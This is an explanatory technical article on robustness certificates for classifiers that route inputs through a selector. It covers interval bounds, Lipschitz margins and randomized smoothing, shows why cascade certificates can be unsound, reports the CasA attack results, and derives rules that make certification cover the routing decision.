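# Robustness certificates that cover the routing decision in models with a learned or confidence-based selector

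## What is a routed classifier, and what does a robustness certificate claim?

A routed classifier is a machine-learning model that contains several models, called components, and a selector (also called a router or gate) that picks which component answers each input. For example, an image classifier might send some photographs to a small network and the rest to a large one.

With two components F1 and F2, one line describes the whole model:

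F(x) = S(x)·F1(x) + (1 − S(x))·F2(x)

Here x is the input, F1(x) and F2(x) are class labels written as numbers, and S(x), the selector's output, is either 0 or 1. If S(x) = 1 the second term vanishes and F1 answers; if S(x) = 0 the first term vanishes and F2 answers. The formula looks like an average but never acts as one, since exactly one label survives. With K components the selector returns a number from 1 to K, and the formula becomes

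F(x) = 1[S(x) = 1]·F1(x) + … + 1[S(x) = K]·FK(x)

where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

The two-component form comes from ACE, an architecture that *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) introduced for classifiers that must withstand tampering. In ACE, F1 is a certification network, trained so that one can prove properties of its predictions. F2 is a core network, which is accurate but normally has no such proofs. Other designs use the proofs themselves to route inputs. A cascade, for example, uses the first component that certifies its own prediction.

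### The accuracy that certified models give up

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can change the class a neural network assigns to it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. One response is to train networks whose predictions provably stay the same under such changes, but these networks make more mistakes on ordinary images.

Making a classifier provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) trained provably robust classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The model tuned for small perturbations classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the one tuned for large perturbations classified 44% correctly. Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based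 Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes networks from certified training as generally far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a significant loss of standard performance.

Attempts to prove that an accurate network is robust after it has been trained mostly fail, because the worst-case running time of the proof algorithms grows exponentially with network size. De Palma notes that these algorithms do not finish in reasonable time even on networks trained to resist known attacks.

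The selector therefore sends some inputs to the certification network, where a proof is available, and the others to the core network, where accuracy is higher. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on ImageNet. The certification network alone classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the core network alone classified 83.4%. At one setting of the selector, the combination reached 80.0%, with proofs of robustness for 28.2% of images at a perturbation size of 1.0, compared with 42.2% for the certification network alone. The routed model thus recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave up about a third of the proofs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% accuracy with proofs for 27.5% of images.

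### What a certificate establishes

All of these figures depend on what counts as a small change. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring distance, and a radius is meaningful only if the norm is known. The two norms common in this literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a ball of radius 2/255 lets every pixel shift by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

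A classifier F is locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball. A certificate is a proof of this statement for one input, and the certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The true distance to the nearest input that F labels differently may be larger, because the proof can fail at a radius where F is still robust.

Testing cannot replace the proof, because an attack can miss an image that changes the label. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show this with a handwritten eight. A strong attack, with 200 optimization steps and ten random restarts, found no change of label, but exhaustive search found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

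A certifier, the program that issues certificates, is sound if it never certifies a prediction that changes anywhere in the ball. One neighbour with a different prediction is enough to break soundness. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is true whether or not the model has a certificate at that neighbour.

Completeness is the converse of soundness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust, so that every case is decided. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a robust prediction. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete. A certificate they issue is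 as reliable as its proof, but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the prediction is not robust.

A robustness certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, a certificate guarantees that it will also label nearby images of that cat as dogs. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns "dog" for every input is perfectly robust at every radius. Brau and colleagues remark that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at prediction time, which no current method has. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a 2025 position paper, adds that a certificate bounds the distance from the given input to the nearest input with a different predicted class, but the given input may already have been tampered with.

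Checking whether a model's predictions are correct requires labelled test data. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least that radius. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and certifies 50 at radius ε, but 5 of those 50 are misclassified, its natural accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 45%. Some papers define robustness by requiring F(x′) to equal the true label instead of F(x). This is convenient for scoring a test set, but the true label isn't available when the model is in use, so a certificate can then guarantee only that the prediction is stable.

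Improving one of the two accuracies tends to lower the other, and training settings affect the balance between them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that a single pair of accuracies misrepresents a method, and they compare methods over the range of pairs each can reach.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation, the first of three common ways to certify a single network, computes limits on the network's internal values, layer by layer, that hold over the whole ball. Interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation, keeps a separate lower and upper limit for each value.

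For a linear layer Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues represent the limits by a centre μ and a half-width r. The layer turns them into

new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs go because each weight, positive or negative, can stretch the interval in the worst case. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so one simply applies it to both limits.

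Take a tiny network with two inputs and two class scores:

score A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), score B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

At the input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so class A wins. If each input can move by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1), the half-width is (2 + 1)·0.1 = 0.3 for A and (1 + 1)·0.1 = 0.2 for B. Before the ReLU, A lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and B between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU raises B's lower limit to 0. The resulting limits form the logit box, where a logit is a class score. The lowest possible A, 0.5, exceeds the highest possible B, 0.3, which is a certificate that A wins everywhere in the ball.

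At radius 0.2 the same calculation gives a lowest A of 0.2 and a highest B of 0.5, so the proof fails even though the prediction is robust. The lowest A requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest B requires x₁ = 0.8, and no input has both. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they bound each score separately. They certify this prediction up to a radius of 0.14, while the true limit is about 0.23.

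When no ReLU follows the last linear layer, the bounds can be tightened somewhat by bounding the difference between two scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues do. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The bounds are often too loose to be useful on a network trained in the usual way, but Gowal and colleagues found that training against them makes the network adapt until the bounds become tight.

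### A margin divided by a slope

The second method needs one number about the network, a Lipschitz constant L. It guarantees that moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most L·d. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2·L)

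can change the label. The √2 reflects the fastest way to close the gap, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. Brau and colleagues state the result for other norms as well; for ℓ∞, with both distances in that norm, a 2 replaces the √2.

In the tiny network the margin is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix, the most by which it can lengthen any vector, and here that is about 2.30. ReLU lengthens nothing, so L = 2.30 for the whole network. The certified radius is 0.7 / (1.414 × 2.30), or about 0.215. The nearest input with a different label lies about 0.313 away, so this certificate also falls short of the truth. (One cannot compare 0.215 with the 0.14 above, since the norms differ.)

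The size of the certificate depends on L. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound for a deep network, but the bound is often much too large. For a network trained without regard to L, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it was about 40 times too large, which makes the certificate 40 times too small. Later designs fix the constant of each layer in advance, usually at 1, and train for large margins. Computing a certificate then takes a single run of the network. This approach is hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

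### A vote under noise

Randomized smoothing, the third method, certifies a different classifier from the one it starts with. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to x after one adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its prediction at every point closer to x, in ℓ2 distance, than

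R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73.

The proof finds the worst case for f, assuming only that, with two classes, f returns the top class with probability at least pA on noise centred at x. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise. Among all classifiers consistent with pA, the top-class probability falls furthest for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Since f could be such a classifier, the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. The proof uses nothing about the internals of f, which is why smoothing scaled to ImageNet when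 bound propagation could not.

For a neural network, however, nobody can compute pA exactly. One has to estimate it from noisy samples, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often f returns it. They use the count to compute a lower confidence limit for pA, and they set pB to 1 − pA. If f returns the guessed class for 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63. With 900 out of 1,000, the share is the same but the limit drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

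An unlucky sample can still put the limit above the true pA, in which case the radius may be too large. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1% per input. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies agree, because a finite sample cannot establish that pA equals 1.

### The selector's input

Each of these methods takes one function and bounds what it does over the ball. In a routed classifier the selector is a function of the input too. When an attacker replaces x with x + δ, the model computes

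F(x + δ) = S(x + δ)·F1(x + δ) + (1 − S(x + δ))·F2(x + δ)

and the perturbation enters S as well as F1 and F2.

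## Why does a certificate fail when the selector is left out of it?

A certificate for F1 guarantees that F1(x + δ) is the same for every allowed δ, but it guarantees nothing about the selector's choice, S(x + δ). If the selector switches to F2 anywhere in the ball, the model returns F2's label there, which the certificate does not cover. Certifying F2 as well is not enough, because F1 and F2 can each keep one label over the whole ball and still disagree. Cascades are the clearest example, since the certifier for the whole cascade can be unsound even when the certifier for each component is sound.

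### How a cascade chooses its answer

A cascade tries its components F0, F1, … in a fixed order. Let Cj(x) be 1 if the certifier of Fj succeeds at x for radius ε, and 0 if it fails. The selector is then

S(x) = the smallest j for which Cj(x) = 1

Whenever one component certifies, the cascade reports that certificate as its own. If none does, the version that Mangal and colleagues analyse returns the last component's label without a certificate.

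In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) proposed cascades to offset a side effect of certified training. Training a network against worst-case bounds acts as a heavy penalty on its weights, so many filters shrink to exactly zero and much of the network goes unused. To build a cascade, they trained several networks in sequence. They trained the first on the whole training set, removed the examples that network certified, trained the next on the remainder, and repeated the process.

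The cascade appeared to substantially reduce robust error, the share of test images that a model fails to classify correctly with a certificate. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, robust error fell from 46.1% for a single residual network to 36.4% for the cascade. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best figure at radius 0.1 fell from 3.7% to 3.1%. Wong and colleagues presented these numbers as upper bounds on the error under any attack within the ball. They also reported that the residual network's error on unaltered images rose from 31.7% to 35.9% with the cascade.

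### Two sound certifiers and an unsound cascade

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the ball has radius 1. F0 labels points below 0 blue and all others red, and F1 does the same with a boundary at 1.6. Each certifier succeeds when the input is more than 1 away from its component's boundary, so both are sound.

At the input 0.5, F0's boundary is 0.5 away, so its certifier fails. F1's boundary is 1.1 away, so F1 certifies blue and the cascade returns "blue, certified". An attacker then moves the input to 1.1, a distance of 0.6. F0's boundary is now 1.1 away, so F0 certifies red. Because F0 comes first in the order, the cascade returns "red, certified". F1 still labels the new point blue, as its certificate guaranteed, but the cascade no longer uses F1.

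| Input | F0 | F1 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | blue, certified | blue, certified | blue, certified (from F0) |
| −1 to 0.6 | no certificate | blue, certified | blue, certified (from F1) |
| 0.6 to 1 | no certificate | blue, no certificate | blue, no certificate (from F1) |
| above 1 | red, certified | blue or red | red, certified (from F0) |

The cascade changes label at 1, where F0's certifier begins to succeed, even though neither component has a boundary there. As a result, the cascade issues false certificates for all inputs between 0 and 0.6 and between 1 and 2.

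The same two points show that the selector can switch to either an earlier or a later component. A small step from 0.5 lets an earlier component take over. A small step back from 1.1, where F0 answers, makes F0's certifier fail, so F1 takes over.

### Theorem 2.8

Mangal and colleagues call a method of combining classifiers soundness-preserving if the combination has a sound certifier whenever all the components do. Their Theorem 2.8 is that cascading is not soundness-preserving. The proof is a counterexample with two components and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart:

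- At x, F0 has no certificate and F1 certifies the label y.
- At x′, F0 certifies a different label y′, and F1 predicts y without a certificate.

The cascade returns "y, certified" at x and "y′, certified" at x′, which contradicts the certificate at x.

Sound certifiers permit this combination. F1's certificate at x covers x′, so F1 must predict y at x′, and it does. F0's certificate at x′ covers x, so F0 must predict y′ at x, which is possible because F0 has no certificate at x. The points 0.5 and 1.1 on the line meet every condition, with blue for y and red for y′, so the example above is a complete proof.

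When every certifier fails, the algorithm that Wong and colleagues published returns "no certificate", while the one in the theorem returns the last component's label. The counterexample still applies, because some component certifies at each of its two points.

The theorem shows that the soundness of a cascade's components doesn't guarantee the soundness of the cascade. Some cascades are still sound. For example, if all the components agree on every input, it doesn't matter which one answers. How often a trained cascade issues false certificates has to be measured.

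### Attacking the published cascades

To measure this, Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack called CasA (cascade attack) and ran it on 15 cascades, each with two to seven components, that Wong and colleagues had released. They left out the residual networks behind the 36.4% figure because the released version contained only one component.

Given an input x that the cascade labels y, CasA first lists the components an attacker could use. It leaves out any component that predicts y at x, because if that component certified another label at a point x′ in the ball, the certificate would also cover x and contradict its prediction there. CasA keeps the last component even if it predicts y at x, because that component can answer by default without certifying anything.

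For each target, CasA then searches the ball for a point where the target certifies its label and all earlier components fail to certify theirs. If the target is the last component, it only has to predict a label other than y. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps to improve the objective and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the ball. Mangal and colleagues allowed 100 steps.

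Running the certifiers inside this search is slow, so they used a substitute based on class scores. CasA raises the target's score for its own label and pushes the scores of the earlier components towards equality, since a small margin usually means a boundary is near. On one MNIST cascade, the substitute cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06. It also made the attack a little weaker, as the cascade still classified 7.67% of the images correctly, compared with 4.93% with the real certifiers.

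The table gives the results with the faster attack. The best component's column shows its certified accuracy, which is valid because the component's certifier is sound. The last column shows the share of test images that the cascade classified correctly and for which CasA found no change of label.

| Dataset and norm | Radius | Networks | Best component, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
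|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | small, exact bounds | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
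| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.58 | small, exact bounds | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.58 | small | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.58 | large | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255 | small | 46.05% | 49.89% | 49.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255 | large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |
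| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255 | residual | 51.65% | 58.65% | 56.68% |

All 15 cascades issued false certificates. In the first row, the cascade's nominal certified accuracy was 96.33% (the paper's abstract gives 97%), but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the cascade of large networks at radius 2/255 had a nominal certified accuracy of 64.87% and an accuracy under attack of 58.15%. CasA refuted the certificates for 82% to 89% of the correct, certified predictions on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, but only 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm.

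The MNIST collapse came almost entirely from F0 losing its certificate. F0, the best component in the first row, certifies 95.54% of the digits correctly by itself, so the later components supplied less than one percentage point of the 96.33%. When F0 has certified the right label at x, it cannot certify a wrong one within the ball, so the attack can succeed only by making F0's certifier fail so that a later component answers. Those components had trained only on the few digits that F0 could not certify, which probably explains why they were so often wrong about the others.

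### Is a cascade less robust than its best component?

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best component. In their results, it was lower in 7 of the 15 rows, all on MNIST, and one of those differences was only 0.06 percentage points. In the other eight rows, which include every CIFAR-10 cascade, it was 1.1 to 6.9 points higher.

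The comparison on CIFAR-10 is inconclusive, however, so those eight rows do not show that cascading helped. The cascade's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true robustness, because CasA may miss a change of label, while the component's certified accuracy is a lower limit on the component's robustness. Mangal and colleagues have stronger support for their conclusion that the published certified accuracies of cascades are invalid, since this requires only that the certifier be unsound.

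### Certifying a cascade whose components agree

The argument that CasA uses to discard useless targets also yields a sound certificate. Mangal and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Certify the label y at x if two conditions hold:

- the last component certifies y at x;
- every earlier component predicts y at x, with or without a certificate.

This is sound because the system predicts y at every x′ in the ball. If at least one component certifies its prediction at x′, the first such component answers. Its certificate covers x, where it predicts y, so the label it certifies at x′ must also be y. If no component certifies at x′, the last one answers by default, and its certificate at x guarantees that it still predicts y.

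On the line, this rule correctly does not certify 0.5, where F0 predicts red and F1 predicts blue. It certifies −0.5, where both predict blue and F1 has a certificate. The cascade does predict blue everywhere between −1.5 and 0.5.

The rule gives up the main attraction of a cascade, though. It requires a certificate from the last component, so it can never certify more inputs than that component certifies alone. Components trained on one another's leftovers also tend to disagree. When Mangal and colleagues gave the six components from the first row of the table one vote each, the winning label was correct for 61.68% of the digits. Unanimous components would always win such a vote, so the agreement rule could certify at most 61.68% of the digits correctly, while F0 alone certifies 95.54%. (Mangal and colleagues prove that a weighted vote can be certified soundly without unanimity.)

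### Certifying the first component at twice the radius

The certificate is also sound if F0 answers everywhere in the ball. This too is a derivation. Suppose F0 predicts the same label at every point within 2ε of x, and take any x′ within ε of x. By the triangle inequality, every point within ε of x′ lies within 2ε of x, so F0 is robust at x′ for radius ε. If its certifier detects this, F0 answers at x′ with the same label as at x, and the later components are not used.

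On the line, the input 2.1 is a distance of 2.1 from F0's boundary. An attacker who moves the input by 1 can only bring it down to 1.1, where F0 still certifies red.

The argument holds only if the certifier succeeds at every x′, and a certificate at x for radius 2ε doesn't always guarantee this. A complete verifier meets this condition because it certifies every robust prediction. So does a certifier that divides the margin by a global Lipschitz constant. When the input moves by a distance d, the certified radius margin / (√2·L) shrinks by at most d, so a radius of 2ε at x leaves at least ε at x′. Interval bounds also work for ℓ∞ balls, because shrinking the input intervals never widens the output intervals.

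The certifier in the cascades of Wong and colleagues comes with no such guarantee. When the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, their method bounds the ReLU from below by the line

u/(u − l)·z

whose slope depends on the range. Consider a network with one input z, in which the top class leads the runner-up by

ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.03

If z can range from −1 to 1, the line is z/2. It cancels the −z/2, so the lead is at least 0.03 and the certifier succeeds. If z can range only from −0.75 to 0.25, the line becomes z/4. The bound on the lead is now −z/4 + 0.03, which drops to −0.0325 at z = 0.25, and the certifier fails. The certifier therefore certifies the ball of radius 1 around 0 but not the ball of radius 0.5 around −0.25, which lies inside it. A cascade would then skip F0 at −0.25 even though F0's prediction is stable there.

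With a suitable certifier, the label y is certified at x if some component certifies it for radius 2ε and every earlier component predicts y at x. Any earlier component that answers inside the ball must then return y, and if none answers, the component certified for 2ε does. Different components can provide the 2ε certificate for different inputs, so the cascade may certify more inputs at that radius than any single component does.

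Certifying at the larger radius lowers certified accuracy, however. Among the single networks in the table, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 52.65% at radius 2/255 but 20.58% at 8/255. The radius here increases fourfold and the networks differ, so these figures indicate only roughly how much accuracy would fall if the radius doubled.

### A cascade designed around the larger ball

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) describes a cascade that includes the doubled radius, but Mangal and colleagues still list it as unsound. Whether their objection applies depends on what one takes the cascade to guarantee.

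Blum and colleagues start with a training method whose classifiers are accurate but robust on only a small share β of inputs, say 10%, and ask whether it can be used to build a classifier that is robust on 90%. For a target radius γ, their algorithm trains a component, keeps only the examples on which that component is not robust at radius 2γ, trains the next component on those, and repeats. At prediction time, a component answers at a point z if its prediction is constant within γ of z. Otherwise it abstains, and z passes to the next component.

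The repairs above rely on two facts from their Lemma 3. Let x be an unperturbed input and z any point within γ of it. At z, a component either returns the label it predicts at x or abstains. If the component is robust at x for radius 2γ, it never abstains at z.

From this they bound the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified. Each round covers at least a share β of what the earlier rounds left, so after T rounds at most (1 − β)^T of the inputs remain uncovered. A component that answers wrongly at z must also mislabel x itself, which makes such errors as rare as ordinary mistakes. If e is the error rate of each component on unperturbed inputs from the distribution it trained on, the total is at most

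e/β + (1 − β)^T

With β = 0.1, 30 components and e = 0.5%, the bound is 5% + 4.2%, or about 9.2%. The result holds with high probability over the training data.

Theorem 2.8 does not contradict this bound, which concerns the average over all inputs and does not certify any particular one. If F0 and F1 from the line followed the prediction rule of Blum and colleagues, the cascade would still return blue at 0.5 and red at 1.1. The two components disagree at 0.5, so one of them mislabels it, and the bound only limits how common such inputs can be. A user who receives an answer for a single input cannot tell whether it is one of them. Treating that answer as a certificate for the cascade would be unsound, for the reason Mangal and colleagues give. A certificate would require checking at that input that some component is robust for 2γ and that all earlier components agree with it.

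The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The true label must never change within the ball, and the training method must achieve the share β in every round, although the remaining examples may get harder. Blum and colleagues leave open whether methods for neural networks achieve this share. They also assume that one can check exactly whether a prediction is constant within γ. If the certifier is sound but incomplete, a component that answers at z still gives the label it predicts at x, but it may abstain where the proof requires an answer.

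Blum and colleagues show that when β is at most one half, robustness at the ordinary radius, instead of the doubled one, is not enough in general. Their counterexample has infinitely many pairs of inputs in which both inputs can be perturbed to the same point. A learner that labels these shared points at random is correct on every unperturbed input and robust on half of them on average, yet no learner can guarantee a robust error below one half. When β exceeds one half, a standard method that combines classifiers by majority vote works at the ordinary radius.

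The radius also determines which examples the later components train on. Wong and colleagues removed every example that F0 certified at radius ε, including those where a perturbation of at most ε makes F0's certifier fail. Filtering at 2ε, as Blum and colleagues recommend, would have kept the examples on which F0 is not robust at that radius, so the later components would have trained on them.

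## What must be proved for a certificate to cover the routing decision?

A certificate for a routed classifier has to cover every component that might answer somewhere in the perturbation ball. A component j is reachable at x within radius r if the selector chooses it at some point of the ball:

S(x′) = j for some x′ in B(x, r)

The component that answers at x itself is always reachable, because x lies in its own ball. The general rule is as follows.

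*If every component reachable within r predicts the same label y at x and has a certificate there for radius r, then the routed model predicts y everywhere in B(x, r).*

To prove it, take any x′ in the ball and let j be the component that the selector chooses there. Then j is reachable, so Fj predicts y at x and has a certificate for radius r. That certificate covers x′, so Fj(x′) = y. The routed model uses Fj at x′, so it also returns y.

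The proof uses nothing about how the selector works, so the rule applies equally to a trained network, an entropy threshold or a cascade. (In the cascade on the line, both components are reachable from 0.5 and they disagree there, so the rule correctly gives no certificate.)

The proof works for any list that includes all the reachable components, even if it includes others too. A certifier can therefore start with all K components and remove only those that it can prove the selector never chooses in the ball. Loose bounds on the selector leave extra components on the list, which may prevent certification but cannot produce a false certificate. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a probabilistic version of this idea to language models by certifying that the selection stays inside a larger pool of components.

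### The certified radius of a routed model

The rule computes a certified radius for the whole model from the certified radius rj and entry radius tj of each component j. Below tj, the certifier can prove that the selector never chooses j. The component that answers at x has an entry radius of 0.

Below tj, component j cannot affect the output. From tj onwards, it must predict y and have a certificate. It therefore limits the radius of the whole model to

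max(tj, rj) if Fj(x) = y, and tj if Fj(x) ≠ y

and the certified radius of the model is the smallest of these limits.

Suppose that the selector chooses A at x, that B becomes reachable at 0.3, and that C becomes reachable at 0.9.

| Component | Label at x | Entry radius | Certified radius | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | cat | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

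The model's certified radius is 0.7. Within 0.3 of x, only A can answer. Between 0.3 and 0.7 the selector may switch to B, but B also predicts cat there. Beyond 0.7, B might predict something else at a point where the selector chooses it. C's certificate is no help, because it guarantees the label dog. If B's certified radius were 0.95, the model's would be 0.9, where C enters. (A limit set by an entry radius excludes the limit itself, since C may already answer at exactly 0.9.)

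A simpler approach requires a proof that the selector never changes its choice. The selector's certified radius is then the smallest entry radius among the other components, and the model's certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the chosen component's. In the example this is min(0.3, 1.0) = 0.3, less than half the radius that the agreement between A and B supports. If B predicted dog, the general rule would also give 0.3, so requiring a constant selector would not reduce the certified radius.

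A component without a certificate has rj = 0, so its limit is its entry radius even if it predicts y. The core network in ACE normally has no certificate. Horváth and colleagues note that a certificate for ACE therefore requires certificates for both the selector and the certification network. If the selector sends x itself to the core network, the certified radius is 0.

### Where the rule is too strict

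The rule is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. It requires B to keep its label over the whole ball, although B's label matters only where the selector chooses B. In the example, the nearest point where B predicts dog might be 0.75 away, in a direction where the selector still chooses A. That mistake would not affect the output, but the rule still certifies a radius of only 0.7.

The exact condition combines the selector and the component in one query for each j:

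Is there an x′ in B(x, r) with S(x′) = j and Fj(x′) ≠ y?

The routed model predicts y throughout the ball exactly when, for every component j, the ball contains no point x′ where the selector chooses j and Fj(x′) is not y. If such a point exists, the model returns Fj(x′) there, so its prediction is not y. Conversely, if the model returns another label at some x′ in the ball, then x′ is such a point for the component that the selector chooses there.

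A separate proof must show that one of the two conditions fails everywhere in the ball, while the joint query only requires that they never hold at the same point. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with x = 0 and r = 1. The selector chooses A up to 0.5 and B beyond it. A predicts cat below 0.7 and dog from 0.7 on, and B predicts dog up to 0.2 and cat beyond it.

| Part of the ball | Selector's choice | A | B | Output |
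|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.2 | A | cat | dog | cat |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | A | cat | cat | cat |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | B | cat | cat | cat |
| 0.7 to 1 | B | dog | cat | cat |

The model outputs cat everywhere in the ball, but the separate proofs all fail because the selector changes its choice inside the ball, each component changes its label, and A and B disagree at x. The general rule certifies the model only up to radius 0.5, where the selector can first choose B.

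The joint queries have no solution. The query for A requires x′ ≤ 0.5 and x′ ≥ 0.7, and the query for B requires x′ > 0.5 and x′ ≤ 0.2. A selector that has learned where each component is reliable would tend to produce this pattern, because each component would make most of its mistakes on inputs the selector sends elsewhere.

### Proving that the joint query has no solution

Interval bounds alone cannot settle the query for A. The selector's score is s = x′ − 0.5, and it chooses A when s ≤ 0. A's lead for cat over dog is a = 0.7 − x′. Over the ball, s lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and a lies between −0.3 and 1.7. Like the bounds on the tiny network's two scores, these intervals allow a combination that cannot occur, s ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0.

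One solution is to bound a combination of s and a. Here s + a = 0.2 at every point, so s and a cannot both be zero or negative.

Another option is to split the ball, for example at 0.6. To the left of 0.6, a is at least 0.1, so A predicts cat. To the right, s is at least 0.1, so the selector does not choose A. Interval bounds are enough to prove that neither half contains a solution.

Branch and bound repeats this splitting automatically. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the query, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. It can split the input region, as above, or split on whether the input to one ReLU is positive or negative. Once the verifier has fixed the case of every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which a solver can decide exactly.

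A mixed-integer program expresses all the cases at once. The variables for x′ feed both the selector and Fj, which is what makes the query joint. An ℓ∞ ball adds a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and linear layers become linear equations. For a ReLU whose input z can lie anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0, the program introduces an output variable v and a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·d, v ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

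Setting d = 1 forces v = z, and setting d = 0 forces v = 0. If the selector chooses the component with the highest score, S(x′) = j means that score j is at least as large as every other, which is a list of linear inequalities. The condition Fj(x′) ≠ y means that some other class scores at least as high as y, so one can run a separate query for each other class, adding one inequality to each. If no query has a solution, the model is robust. Except in exact ties, a solution is an input at which the routed model changes its label, which one can confirm by running the model.

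### What a joint proof costs

With K components and C classes, there are at most K(C − 1) queries, or 27 for three components and ten classes. Most of them may be unnecessary, because a component needs no query if quickly computed bounds show that the selector never chooses it in the ball, or if it already has a certificate for y at radius r.

The remaining queries are harder than certifying the component alone because each one also includes the selector's ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU whose input sign the bounds don't determine. Twenty such ReLUs in the selector would multiply the number of cases by about a million.

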